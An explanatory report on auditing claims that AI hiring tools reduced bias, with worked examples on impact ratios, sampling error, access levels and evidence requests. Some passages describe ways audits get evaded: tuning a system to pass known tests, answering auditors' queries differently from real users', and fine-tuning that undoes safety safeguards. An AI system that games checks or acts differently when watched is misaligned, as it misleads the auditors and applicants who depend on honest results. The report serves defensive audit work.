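# Checking bias mitigations in AI systems with information from the provider

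## Bias mitigations and the kinds of access an auditor can have

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a place to live, and these systems can give one group of people worse results than another. Auditors usually measure bias as a disparity in decisions or errors between men and women, between racial groups or between other groups that the law protects. A disparity does not by itself show whether a system is unfair or unlawful, since the groups may differ in ways that matter for the decision. A bias mitigation is a deliberate change to a system intended to reduce a disparity, and the version without the change is the baseline model.

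The provider builds the system and claims to have reduced its bias. The deployer, such as an employer or a lender, uses the system on people. The auditor, who may be an independent reviewer, a regulator, a buyer, a court's expert or a researcher, has to judge the provider's claim. An audit produces information that others can act on, as Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*, but it does not by itself hold anyone to account.

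This section uses an invented example, a résumé screener that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. At first it passes 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women. The provider then retrains it on reweighted data, in which some past applications count more than others. The provider reports that the new version passes 28% of men and 25.2% of women, and credits the reweighting for the smaller gap.

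### Measuring a disparity

Those four percentages are selection rates. New York City regulates automated hiring tools, and *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York gives the standard calculation, with an example in which 40 of 100 Hispanic women who apply get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For women in the invented screener, it was 21/30, or 0.70, before the mitigation and 25.2/28, or 0.90, afterwards. Part of the rise came from the drop in the men's rate from 30% to 28%. If the men's rate had stayed at 30%, the ratio would have reached only 0.84. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* allows an employer to use a tool that selects or classifies candidates only if an audit within the past year has calculated selection rates and impact ratios.

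The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines of the EEOC (1978), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a selection procedure that disadvantages a group. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if a screener treated both sexes alike, a gap as large as 30% against 21% would still occur by chance about one time in seven with 100 men and 100 women. With 1,000 of each, it would occur a few times in a million.

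The rule's legal standing has weakened. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) replied that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations, and that courts still cite the Guidelines. The EEOC also wants to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, though no final rule had yet appeared. The ratio remains useful even if the threshold is dropped.

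Equal error rates, unlike equal selection rates, take into account whether the applicants were qualified. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the usual formal version, equalized odds. It holds when the system's decision, Ŷ, is independent of the person's group, A, once Y, whether the person is really qualified, is fixed. In the screener, qualified men and women would have the same chance of passing, and unqualified men and women would have the same chance as each other. To check this, an auditor has to know who was really qualified, and employers seldom learn that about the people they turned away.

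The measures can conflict. If 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are qualified, a screener that never makes a mistake has equal error rates for both groups but an impact ratio of 0.75. So a claim of "reduced bias" means little unless the provider names the measure. Ferrara adds that equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another. The two effects can cancel in the totals even though individual women still gain or lose because of their sex.

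### Where a mitigation can act

Ferrara sorts mitigations by whether they come before, during or after training. Before training, the provider changes the data. The screener's reweighting is an example of this. If past recruiters advanced few women, the provider can give more weight to the records of the women they did advance. Changing the data works with almost any type of model, but it can also destroy patterns that legitimately predicted job performance.

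During training, the provider can change the objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Ordinarily this is prediction error, E. A fairness-aware objective might be E + λD, where D measures the disparity and λ sets how much accuracy the provider will give up to reduce it. Ferrara rates this approach as typically the best for balancing accuracy against fairness, though it is tied to a particular model design.

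After training, the provider can adjust the model's results without changing the model. It might change the score an applicant needs to pass, or add a filter that blocks or rewrites certain outputs. This is attractive for a system already in service because it requires no retraining, but the adjustments can make the results worse in other respects.

A screener built on a large language model offers the provider more places to intervene:

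- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The provider might use pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, with the same target score for both.
- Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally on the way from input to output. If some pattern in them tracks the applicant's sex, the provider can try to remove that pattern each time the model runs.
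- System instructions are text that the provider or deployer places ahead of every résumé, such as an order to disregard sex. They leave the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, untouched.

Any of these changes might have produced the screener's 0.90, and a recruiter could not tell from the shortlists which one had. Some are much easier to reverse than others. An employee can delete a system instruction in seconds, and a deployer may be free to reset the passing score, but the effect of reweighting stays in the model's weights until someone retrains the model.

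### What an auditor can reach

An audit compares evidence, such as test results, with a stated claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a paper on whether systems keep working under disturbance, also lists logs, data, documentation and records of development and deployment as evidence. An auditor's access determines which of these they can use. The most widely used terms for kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The table applies that paper's categories to the screener.

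| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit matched résumés under male and female names and compare the decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as output probabilities or a few activations | See how narrowly the model rejected someone, where the product shows only pass or fail |
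| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), plus the ability to fine-tune | Look for traces of sex inside the model, or test whether a little more training brings the gap back |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, settings and internal test results | Check how much each past application counted in training, and recompute the provider's figures |

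In black-box auditing, an auditor can query the system and see how the whole system responds to an input, but cannot distinguish the effect of a filter from that of the model behind it. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor could collect sample conversations and look for flattery. With the activations, the auditor could also train a separate classifier to guess from them whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot has no information on which to base different treatment. The same test could check whether the screener's activations contain information about sex, though a classifier may miss information that is there because the classifier itself is poor.

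*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate. An auditor might have the training records but not the model's weights, or the reverse. The records matter a great deal for checking a claim about a mitigation. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can judge an attempted fix better with detailed information about it, such as the fine-tuning data and both the old and new model weights. Even permission to query the old version would help, because the auditor could then run the same résumés through both versions.

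Provider-supplied information is anything the provider gives an auditor beyond the system's outputs. Brundage and colleagues list many kinds, including system instructions, successive saved versions of a model, logs, internal evaluations with their test sets and scoring rules, and interviews with staff. They wrote the list for audits of the safety and security of the most capable AI models, but most of the items also exist for a hiring tool.

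Researchers define the access labels differently, so an auditor's report has to list what the auditor received. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, "grey-box" means access to logs, system instructions and deployment settings but not the model's internals, which is roughly what a company has when it deploys another firm's model. Casper and colleagues would class most of that as outside-the-box. They count the ability to fine-tune a model as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the confusion by describing access to the model, information about the model and time for the work separately. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but the point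 about time also applies to bias audits, because an auditor with three days and full access to the weights may get through less than one with a month and good documentation.

An auditor's initial access tends to depend on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. More access is not always necessary. Diakopoulos argues that access should match the scope of the audit, with due weight for privacy, security and trade secrets. Auditors may also need access from several organisations. If the screener runs on another company's language model, the screener's provider can disclose its own instructions and passing score but perhaps not the model's training data, and the employer may hold the only record of who applied.

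### Three questions in one claim

The provider says reweighting raised the screener's impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.90. To judge this claim, an auditor has to check whether the disparity shrank, whether reweighting caused the reduction, and whether the reduction will last when the screener is in use.

Checking whether the disparity is smaller means comparing two figures, which should use the same measure and, if possible, the same applicants. An auditor can test the 0.90 figure by querying the current system. The 0.70 figure comes from an earlier version that the provider may have withdrawn months ago, so an auditor who arrives after the change needs a saved copy of that version or has to rely on records from the time.

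The cause is harder to establish. Suppose the 0.70 was measured on spring applicants and the 0.90 on autumn applicants, and that in between the employer had begun to advertise where more experienced women would see it. The auditor obtains the baseline model and runs it on the autumn applicants. It passes 28% of the men and 23.8% of the women, a ratio of 0.85. Of the 0.20 rise, 0.15 therefore came from the change in applicants and 0.05 from the reweighting. The disparity did shrink, but the provider's explanation is mostly wrong. The cause may not matter to a woman who applied in the autumn, but it matters to the next employer to buy the screener, whose applicants may look like the spring's.

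A real effect can also fade. Suppose an employer with few interview slots raises the passing score until the screener selects 10% of men and 7% of women. The ratio is back at 0.70, although the model and the reweighted training data haven't changed. The provider may also update the model or edit its instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they describe providers that switch to weaker or compressed models under heavy load without telling anyone. A screener with its own fixed weights should change more slowly, while one that calls another company's model over the internet is affected by every change that company makes. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding and letting the finding lapse when a key condition fails. For the ratio of 0.90, those conditions would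 include the model version, the passing score and the mix of applicants in the test.

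## What output queries can show and where they stop

An auditor who can only send résumés to the screener and record its decisions can still learn a good deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor needs at least this much access, because other evidence doesn't establish how a system behaves. The same training data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness, depending on the provider's settings and learning algorithm. The training procedure alone, or the model's design without its weights, doesn't establish the system's behaviour either. An auditor who reads that the provider reweighted past applications knows what the provider tried, but someone has to run the screener to find out how it now treats women.

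Query tests are also practical. The same test works on any model design, so the auditor can repeat it every month and keep using it after the provider replaces the model. The provider need not hand over its code or training data. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part, and consider such access "more than enough" in many cases. Human recruiters are much harder to test this way. Cen and Alur point out that the auditor would have to gather everyone involved to judge the same applications, and that the recruiters could disguise their preferences during the test.

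Queries can also cover cases that never arose. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, drew 1,000 job applicants at random and asked pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tools, to run them through 495 of its models. These applicants had actually faced an average of 1.23 models each. Of the 939 applicants with usable results, each would have been recommended by at least 52 models.

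Output queries can show whether a change in the input causes a change in the decision. If an auditor submits two résumés that differ only in the name, and the screener reliably passes one and rejects the other, the name caused the difference. Testing the mitigation's effect in the same way would require a version of the screener without the mitigation, which the auditor cannot get by querying the current version.

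### How closely a sample fixes the ratio

The screener's ratio of 0.90 comes from one sample of applicants, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Its method produces a range that contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) reviews two ways to calculate one for a ratio of rates. The version based on logarithms, which suits small samples better, is:

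SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

interval = from (p₁/p₂) × e^(−1.96 × SE) to (p₁/p₂) × e^(+1.96 × SE)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for women and men, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of women and men in the sample, and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. With 500 applicants in each group and selection rates of 25.2% for women and 28% for men, SE is 0.105 and the interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.11. The other method, the article's preferred one for larger samples, gives 0.71 to 1.09.

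The provider claims an improvement, so the auditor also needs an interval for the change. The new ratio, 0.90, is 1.29 times the old one, 0.70. The last column below gives an interval for that figure, calculated by the same method and assuming that each version of the screener scored a separate set of applicants.

| Applicants per group | Interval around the new ratio of 0.90 | Interval around the improvement of 1.29 times |
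|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 to 1.43 | 0.66 to 2.51 |
| 500 | 0.73 to 1.11 | 0.95 to 1.73 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 1.17 to 1.41 |

With 500 applicants per group, the auditor cannot rule out that the ratio is below 0.8 or that the new version is no better than the old. Raising the lower end of the interval for the ratio to 0.80 takes about 1,530 applicants per group. If the auditor could run both versions on the same applicants, fewer would usually be needed to detect the improvement, because chance differences between two sets of people would no longer affect the comparison.

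Small samples can suggest a disparity where none exists or hide a real one. De Corte and Lievens (2005), in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*, calculated the exact probability of breaking the four-fifths rule when 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority, compete for 30 places. They assumed that scores follow a bell curve. If both groups score equally well on average, the selection breaks the rule 24% of the time. If the minority scores 0.2 standard deviations lower on average, a modest disadvantage, the selection still satisfies the rule 47% of the time.

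When a sample is inconclusive, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes one answer and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the requirement is a ratio of at least 0.8 and the auditor has 500 applicants per group. If the auditor presumes that the screener complies, the screener passes, because the data do not show a ratio below 0.8. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the screener fails on the same data.

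Cen and Alur add that a test can reject its presumption but never confirm it. So an audit that presumes compliance and finds "no significant disparity" has not shown that the screener is fair. Presuming compliance also gives the provider a reason to share as little data as possible, since a smaller sample is less likely to produce a significant result. When a provider claims to have reduced a bias, the natural presumption is that nothing improved, so the provider has to supply the evidence.

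### One good ratio can cover many bad ones

Even a large sample can mislead if it mixes different jobs. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool passes 60% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse work, but 30% of Black and 45% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each job has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and both jobs have the same number of applicants, the overall pass rates are 45% and 47.5%, a ratio of 0.95. In finance alone, the ratio is 0.67. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses the same two jobs to explain what Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

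Pymetrics screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a model for a client, it compares the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with those of random people in its database. It aims to remove bias from every model. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact.

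Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dating from December 2018 to December 2022. The agreement gave pymetrics no veto over the findings. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, the same as the invented screener's. The company's earlier analysis had also pooled all positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

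The researchers then analysed each position separately, as US guidelines do. They counted adverse impact where a group's ratio fell below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio with all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions examined | 772 | 883 |
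| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper that is the share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one position with adverse impact was 30.7%. Just grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact, and New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge data across both jobs and employers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

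Looking at each job separately makes the estimates less precise. If the invented screener's 5,000 men and 5,000 women had applied for 50 different jobs in equal numbers, each job would have only 100 of each, and the interval around 0.90 would stretch from 0.57 to 1.43. Testing many jobs also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this and counted 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, where they would otherwise have counted 136.

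The study has other limits. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, and results from games may not carry over to résumé screening. The study also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it could not show whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller disparity.

The researchers used the models' outputs and the vendor's records of who had applied for what, and did not need the models' weights. This fits Cen and Alur's argument that, for an outcome measure such as the impact ratio, the main thing an auditor needs beyond queries is the right distribution of applicants. But the study could not establish whether pymetrics' attempts to remove bias had worked, because the researchers had no versions of the models without the mitigation. The disparities might have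 been much worse without it, or just the same.

### A precise ratio can have several causes

The interval of 0.84 to 0.96 for 5,000 applicants per group accounts only for sampling error. It would be just as narrow whether the reweighting caused all of the improvement or none of it. In the earlier example of spring and autumn applicants, most of the improvement came from a change in who applied, and the auditor discovered this only by running the baseline model.

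If an auditor lacks the baseline but the employer kept the spring résumés, the auditor can run them through the current screener. A ratio of 0.90 on those résumés would mean that new applicants do not explain the rise from 0.70. This conclusion assumes that the provider measured the 0.70 correctly, which the auditor cannot check by querying the new version. Any other change to the system could still have caused the rise.

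When one group scores somewhat lower on average, lowering the passing score tends to raise the impact ratio, even though the model stays the same. De Corte and Lievens give the expected ratio as [1 − Φ(c)] / [1 − Φ(c − δ)], where c is the passing score, δ is the gap between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a gap of 0.2 and a large pool of applicants, the ratio is 0.72 if the employer selects 15% of applicants, 0.77 at 25% and 0.82 at 50%. A provider could therefore reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 by lowering the passing score alone.

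The screener's original pass rates of 30% and 21% imply a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations. If the provider had only lowered the passing score until 60% of men passed, the ratio would have risen from 0.70 to 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would have required passing about 82% of men. If the applicants stayed the same, a lower passing score can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the men's pass rate, which instead fell from 30% to 28%. If the autumn applicants were weaker overall, a lower passing score could have contributed without a visible jump in the rates. A provider that published only the two ratios would have hidden the fall in the men's pass rate.

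The auditor could also ask a screener built on a language model to explain its decisions, but Casper and colleagues warn that such explanations tend not to reflect how the model reached its answer. They also warn that many methods that explain a decision by altering the input and observing the output don't reliably identify causes. A controlled experiment on one résumé can show that the name affected that decision, but it is much harder to work out from many such results how the model makes decisions in general.

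### Queries can find failures but cannot rule them out

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor submits 3,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and the screener treats both résumés in every pair the same. If the pairs are a random sample of the real applicants, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the screener treats fewer than about one applicant in 1,000 differently because of their name. Among a million applicants, that could still be nearly 1,000 people. If the pairs are not a random sample, the auditor cannot claim even this limit. For example, the screener might treat names differently only on résumés with long career breaks, and the auditor's pairs might not include any.

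Cen and Alur would accept most of this. In their framework an audit always needs a "model", by which they mean assumptions about where the inputs come from and what kind of algorithm produced the outputs. The disagreement is about how much those assumptions cost, and that depends on the property under test. Two of Cen and Alur's own examples show the difference:

- Group fairness limits the gap between two groups' average selection rates. An average is what samples estimate well, and each further batch of applicants narrows the interval.
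- Individual fairness requires the system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair of applicants x and x′. Here f gives the system's decision, D measures how far apart two decisions are, d measures how different the two people are, and L sets the permitted ratio. One bad pair breaks the rule, so the auditor would have to find the worst pair among all possible ones.

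Casper and colleagues' objection therefore matters little for a test of whether the impact ratio is now 0.90. It matters much more if the provider claims that the screener never treats a woman worse than an equally qualified man, because no sample of good results can prove that claim, even though one bad result can disprove it.

The choice of queries also affects what an auditor finds. If every test résumé belongs to an outstanding candidate, the screener may pass all of them and show no bias, even if it is biased against women near the passing score. Cen and Alur suggest choosing each query based on earlier answers, which would let an auditor concentrate on borderline cases. This finds more failures for the same number of queries, but the auditor still has to guess where to begin. Internal information, such as a record showing that the training data contained few women over 50, can help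 with that.

### Hidden components and familiar tests

The screener may have several parts, even though applicants deal with it as a single system. Suppose it first rejects anyone with a career break of more than two years, which removes 10% of the women and none of the men. The model then passes 28% of the remaining applicants in each group. The final rates are 28% for men and 25.2% for women, the same as the provider reported. In this case, the whole remaining gap comes from the career-break rule, so more reweighting would be the wrong fix.

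Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits partly because they prevent auditors from testing a system's components separately. An auditor who submitted résumés with and without a career break would find that the break matters, but could not tell from the outputs whether the model itself had learned to penalise breaks or another component was responsible. Cen and Alur consider end-to-end testing an advantage, and it is one for measuring what applicants experience. But an auditor needs to know what the other components do before crediting an improvement to one of them.

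An auditor's result can also lose its value if the provider knows the test in advance. Suppose the auditor always uses matched résumés with names from a published list. The provider could delete the name from every résumé before it reaches the model, so that each pair gets identical decisions and the screener passes. The model could still infer an applicant's sex from a women's college, a sports team or a career break, and mark women down as before. Deleting names might be a sincere attempt at mitigation, but the test would greatly overstate its effect.

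Casper and colleagues write that developers who know the tests can correct the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice, but they also list manipulation by developers as an unsolved problem. The guarantee holds only if the auditor and the applicants use the same system, and a provider could answer auditors' queries differently from applicants'.

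An auditor can partly remedy some of these weaknesses while still using only outputs. The auditor can keep the test cases secret, write new ones for each audit and take them from real applications. With language models, it also helps to test in the full context of use, since a screener that looks fair with a short prompt may behave differently when the prompt describes a real company and job. Even with these remedies, the auditor does not learn what the provider changed.

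### What details of the mitigation add

Casper and colleagues give the fine-tuning data and the old and new weights as examples of useful details, and each helps with a question that queries leave open. If the screener had been fine-tuned on pairs of résumés with male and female names, the auditor could see from the data which names and jobs the provider had covered. The auditor could then test other names and jobs to learn whether the model had become fairer in general or only on the training cases. The old weights would supply the baseline model, and the new ones would let the auditor check whether a little further training brings the disparity back.

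That last check has a precedent in work on AI safety. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safeguards of large language models. Those safeguards had worked in ordinary use, so an auditor relying on queries alone would have thought them more robust than they were. An auditor who has only the finished system's outputs cannot investigate whether bias mitigations are equally fragile.

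Cen and Alur object to giving auditors full access to a system. An auditor with enough access could come close to rebuilding it, which puts trade secrets at risk, and audits that depend on one provider's internal design are hard to standardise. Cen and Alur also doubt that internal information can replace testing. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on a draft of its AI law, Google went further and argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur's argument supports only the narrower point that code without the trained model does not determine how the system behaves.

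Cen and Alur propose that auditors first define the property they are testing and then work out what evidence the test requires. "The screener's impact ratio is at least 0.8" is a property of one system, and an auditor can test it by querying that system with a suitable set of applicants. "Reweighting raised the ratio" compares two systems, so the auditor needs to query both. This is a modest request for more access, and the provider could grant it without revealing the weights of either version.

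Querying two versions is enough to measure the effect of the reweighting only if the versions differ in no other way. If the provider lowered the passing score in the same release, a side-by-side test would measure the combined effect of both changes. To separate the two effects, the auditor would need the settings of both versions and a way to run the new model with the old passing score.

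## Turning a provider's claim into a test and a request for evidence

When the screener's provider says "We mitigated gender bias," it might mean that the model no longer receives applicants' names, that men and women now pass at closer rates, or that the screener wrongly rejects fewer qualified women than before. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Before asking for evidence, the auditor should therefore get the provider to agree to a statement specific enough for test results to contradict.

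### Rewriting the claim

A testable claim has eight parts. The last column fills them in for the screener.

| Part | Question for the provider | Answer for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Whom does the claim compare? | Women and men, according to what applicants entered on the form |
| Measure | Which number should change? | The impact ratio |
| Population | For which people? | The 5,000 women and 5,000 men who applied in the autumn |
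| System version | Which version, with which settings? | Version 2, with its current passing score |
| Baseline | Compared with what? | Version 1, with the same passing score and the same applicants |
| Size of effect | How large is the change? | From 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Mechanism | What caused it? | Reweighting the training data, with no other difference between the versions |
| Side effects | What should not get worse? | Accuracy on résumés that recruiters have rated falls by at most one percentage point, and no racial group's impact ratio falls |

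Filling in the table can expose a weak claim before anyone runs a test. If the provider measured the 0.70 on spring applicants, it cannot honestly agree to the baseline row and would have to start from the 0.85 that version 1 reached on the autumn applicants. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) describes how the UK Information Commissioner's Office structures explanations of AI systems as claims, arguments and evidence. Here the auditor has to check both the evidence, which is the provider's original ratios of 0.70 and 0.90, and the argument that only the reweighting differed between them.

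The baseline row specifies the same applicants for both versions because a small effect is hard to detect otherwise. If each version scored a separate set of 5,000 women and 5,000 men, chance could easily explain a rise from 0.85 to 0.90. When both versions score the same people, the auditor can count whose result changed. Version 1 passes 1,190 of the women and version 2 passes 1,260, a net gain of 70. Suppose 270 women newly pass and 200 newly fail. If the new version were equally likely to help or harm a woman whose result changed, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 800 times. The auditor would also learn that 200 women who passed under version 1 fail under version 2, which the ratio doesn't show.

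Even if the passing score stays fixed, retraining can shift every applicant's score upwards, which has much the same effect as lowering the passing score. The auditor should therefore also compare the two versions at passing scores that let the same number of applicants through. The auditor and provider should agree in advance on what result would count against the claim, so that neither can change the standard afterwards.

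The system version matters most when the screener runs on another company's language model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked such models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The tests ran in three rounds over 13 months and took 248,400 calls. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available by the route Facchini had used. The fourth kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

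A claim about such a screener therefore needs to include the underlying model's exact identifier and the date of the test. Facchini also recommends recording the version used for every response. Model providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, so a screener provider that uses another company's model may be unable to restore the baseline.

### What to ask for

The most useful evidence depends on where the provider intervened.

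| Mitigation | What to request | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Changed training data | The data before and after, with the weight of each record, and the training settings for both versions | Which past applications gained influence, and whether anything else changed between the two training runs |
| Changed training objective | The formula, the weight it gives to the disparity, and results for other weights that the provider tried | How much accuracy the provider gave up, and whether the improvement depends on one lucky setting |
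| Fine-tuning | The training examples, and the model's weights from before and after | Which names and jobs the examples covered, and whether the improvement extends to others |
| Changed activations | The code that changes them, and a way to switch it off | Whether the gap returns without the change |
| System instructions | The full old and new text, with dates | Whether the gap returns under the old text |
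| Passing score or output filter | Scores before any cut-off, the old and new passing scores, and the filter's rules | Whether the model changed, or only what happens to its scores |

Whatever the mitigation, the auditor should also ask for the change log, ablation results and the full set of internal tests.

A change log lists what the provider altered between versions and when. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), which the European Data Protection Board commissioned but which is not the Board's official position, includes a request for a version history with the training parameters of every version. It also covers the algorithms that the developers tried and rejected, the test plan and its results, the thresholds for using the model's output, and the proxies among the model's inputs. Proxies are inputs, such as attendance at a women's college, that let a model infer a protected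 characteristic. For key documents, the checklist has one column for a link and another for a justification if the document is unavailable. An auditor can use the same format so that the provider gives a written reason for anything missing from its response.

An ablation removes one component and measures what changes. Suppose the release that introduced the reweighting also dropped a rule that had rejected 10% of the women for long career breaks, and that these women would otherwise have passed as often as other women. The provider could test all four combinations:

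| | Career-break rule kept | Career-break rule dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Old training data | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Reweighted training data | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Reweighting adds 0.11 with the rule in place and 0.12 without it, so it accounts for a little over half of the total rise of 0.20. An auditor who received only the first and last figures might credit reweighting with all the improvement.

The internal tests that the provider hands over should include the failed ones, because a provider that tries several versions and reports only the best will tend to overstate its success. Suppose it tests five versions, each on a separate sample of 500 men and 500 women, and all five have a true ratio of 0.80. The best of the five results will typically be about 0.91. An auditor who saw only that result could take it for a successful mitigation, but an auditor who saw all five could tell that it was probably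 luck.

### From assertion to rerun

The same finding can reach an auditor in forms that differ greatly in value. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. **Assertion.** The provider writes that reweighting raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor can do little except ask for more.
2. **Summary document.** This might be a report of test results or a model card, a short standard description of a model. The auditor can check whether the definitions match the claim and whether the figures agree with each other, but cannot recalculate them.
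3. **Original records.** These include dated test logs and each applicant's score. The auditor can recalculate the ratio and look for missing jobs or people, but only for tests that the provider ran.
4. **Material to rerun.** With both versions of the screener, or with the data and code to retrain them, the auditor can run tests that the provider never tried.

This ranking compares evidence on the same question. A working copy of the screener is better evidence of its current ratio than any report, but a change log may be better evidence of what the provider altered. Records and models can be incomplete or differ from those in use, so the auditor has to check separately that they are authentic.

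*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed ladder for training data. It starts with descriptions of the data and their sources, followed by yes-or-no answers about whether a particular record is in the dataset, then a sample of the records, and finally the whole dataset.

### The form of the data

Original records can still mislead if they are incomplete. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to measure how much this matters. They trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They measured racial disparities on good data, then degraded the data and measured again. They compared three forms of access:

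- totals only, meaning counts of each group's correct and incorrect predictions;
- individual records with the model's predictions, or with the ability to query the model for them;
- individual records without predictions, plus the model's type and settings, so that the auditor had to build a copy.

Totals worked well even after the researchers added random noise to protect people's privacy. They used differential privacy, in which a smaller value of the setting ε means more noise. With more than 5,000 people, the results were reliable even at an ε of 0.05, which shifts each count by about 20 people on average. With 1,000 people, reliable results required an ε of about 0.5, which shifts each count by about two people on average. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to compare how the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm had treated men and women, and the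 results became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

Individual records give an auditor more freedom, but they could go wrong in more ways. The table gives the share of estimates that fell inside the 95% confidence interval from the good data.

| Problem with the records | Result |
|---|---|
| 70% fewer people | The share fell from 100% to 68% on average |
| 1% of values missing from the model's five main inputs, for the disadvantaged group only | The share averaged 72% with access to predictions and 25% with a copied model |
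| Synthetic records in place of real ones | The share was 8% at best |

Small samples sometimes showed bias against the wrong group. When the true gap in the parole model's predictions was 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. Missing inputs were also a problem when the auditor had to query the model with incomplete records. In the insurance model, removing just two or three minor inputs made the estimates unreliable. The provider can prevent this by including the model's original predictions in the file.

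Synthetic records are generated to resemble those of real people. They made every existing disparity look smaller, and one generator made the models look fair whether or not they were. If the screener's provider offers synthetic applicants for privacy reasons, the auditor should ask for noisy totals from real applicants instead.

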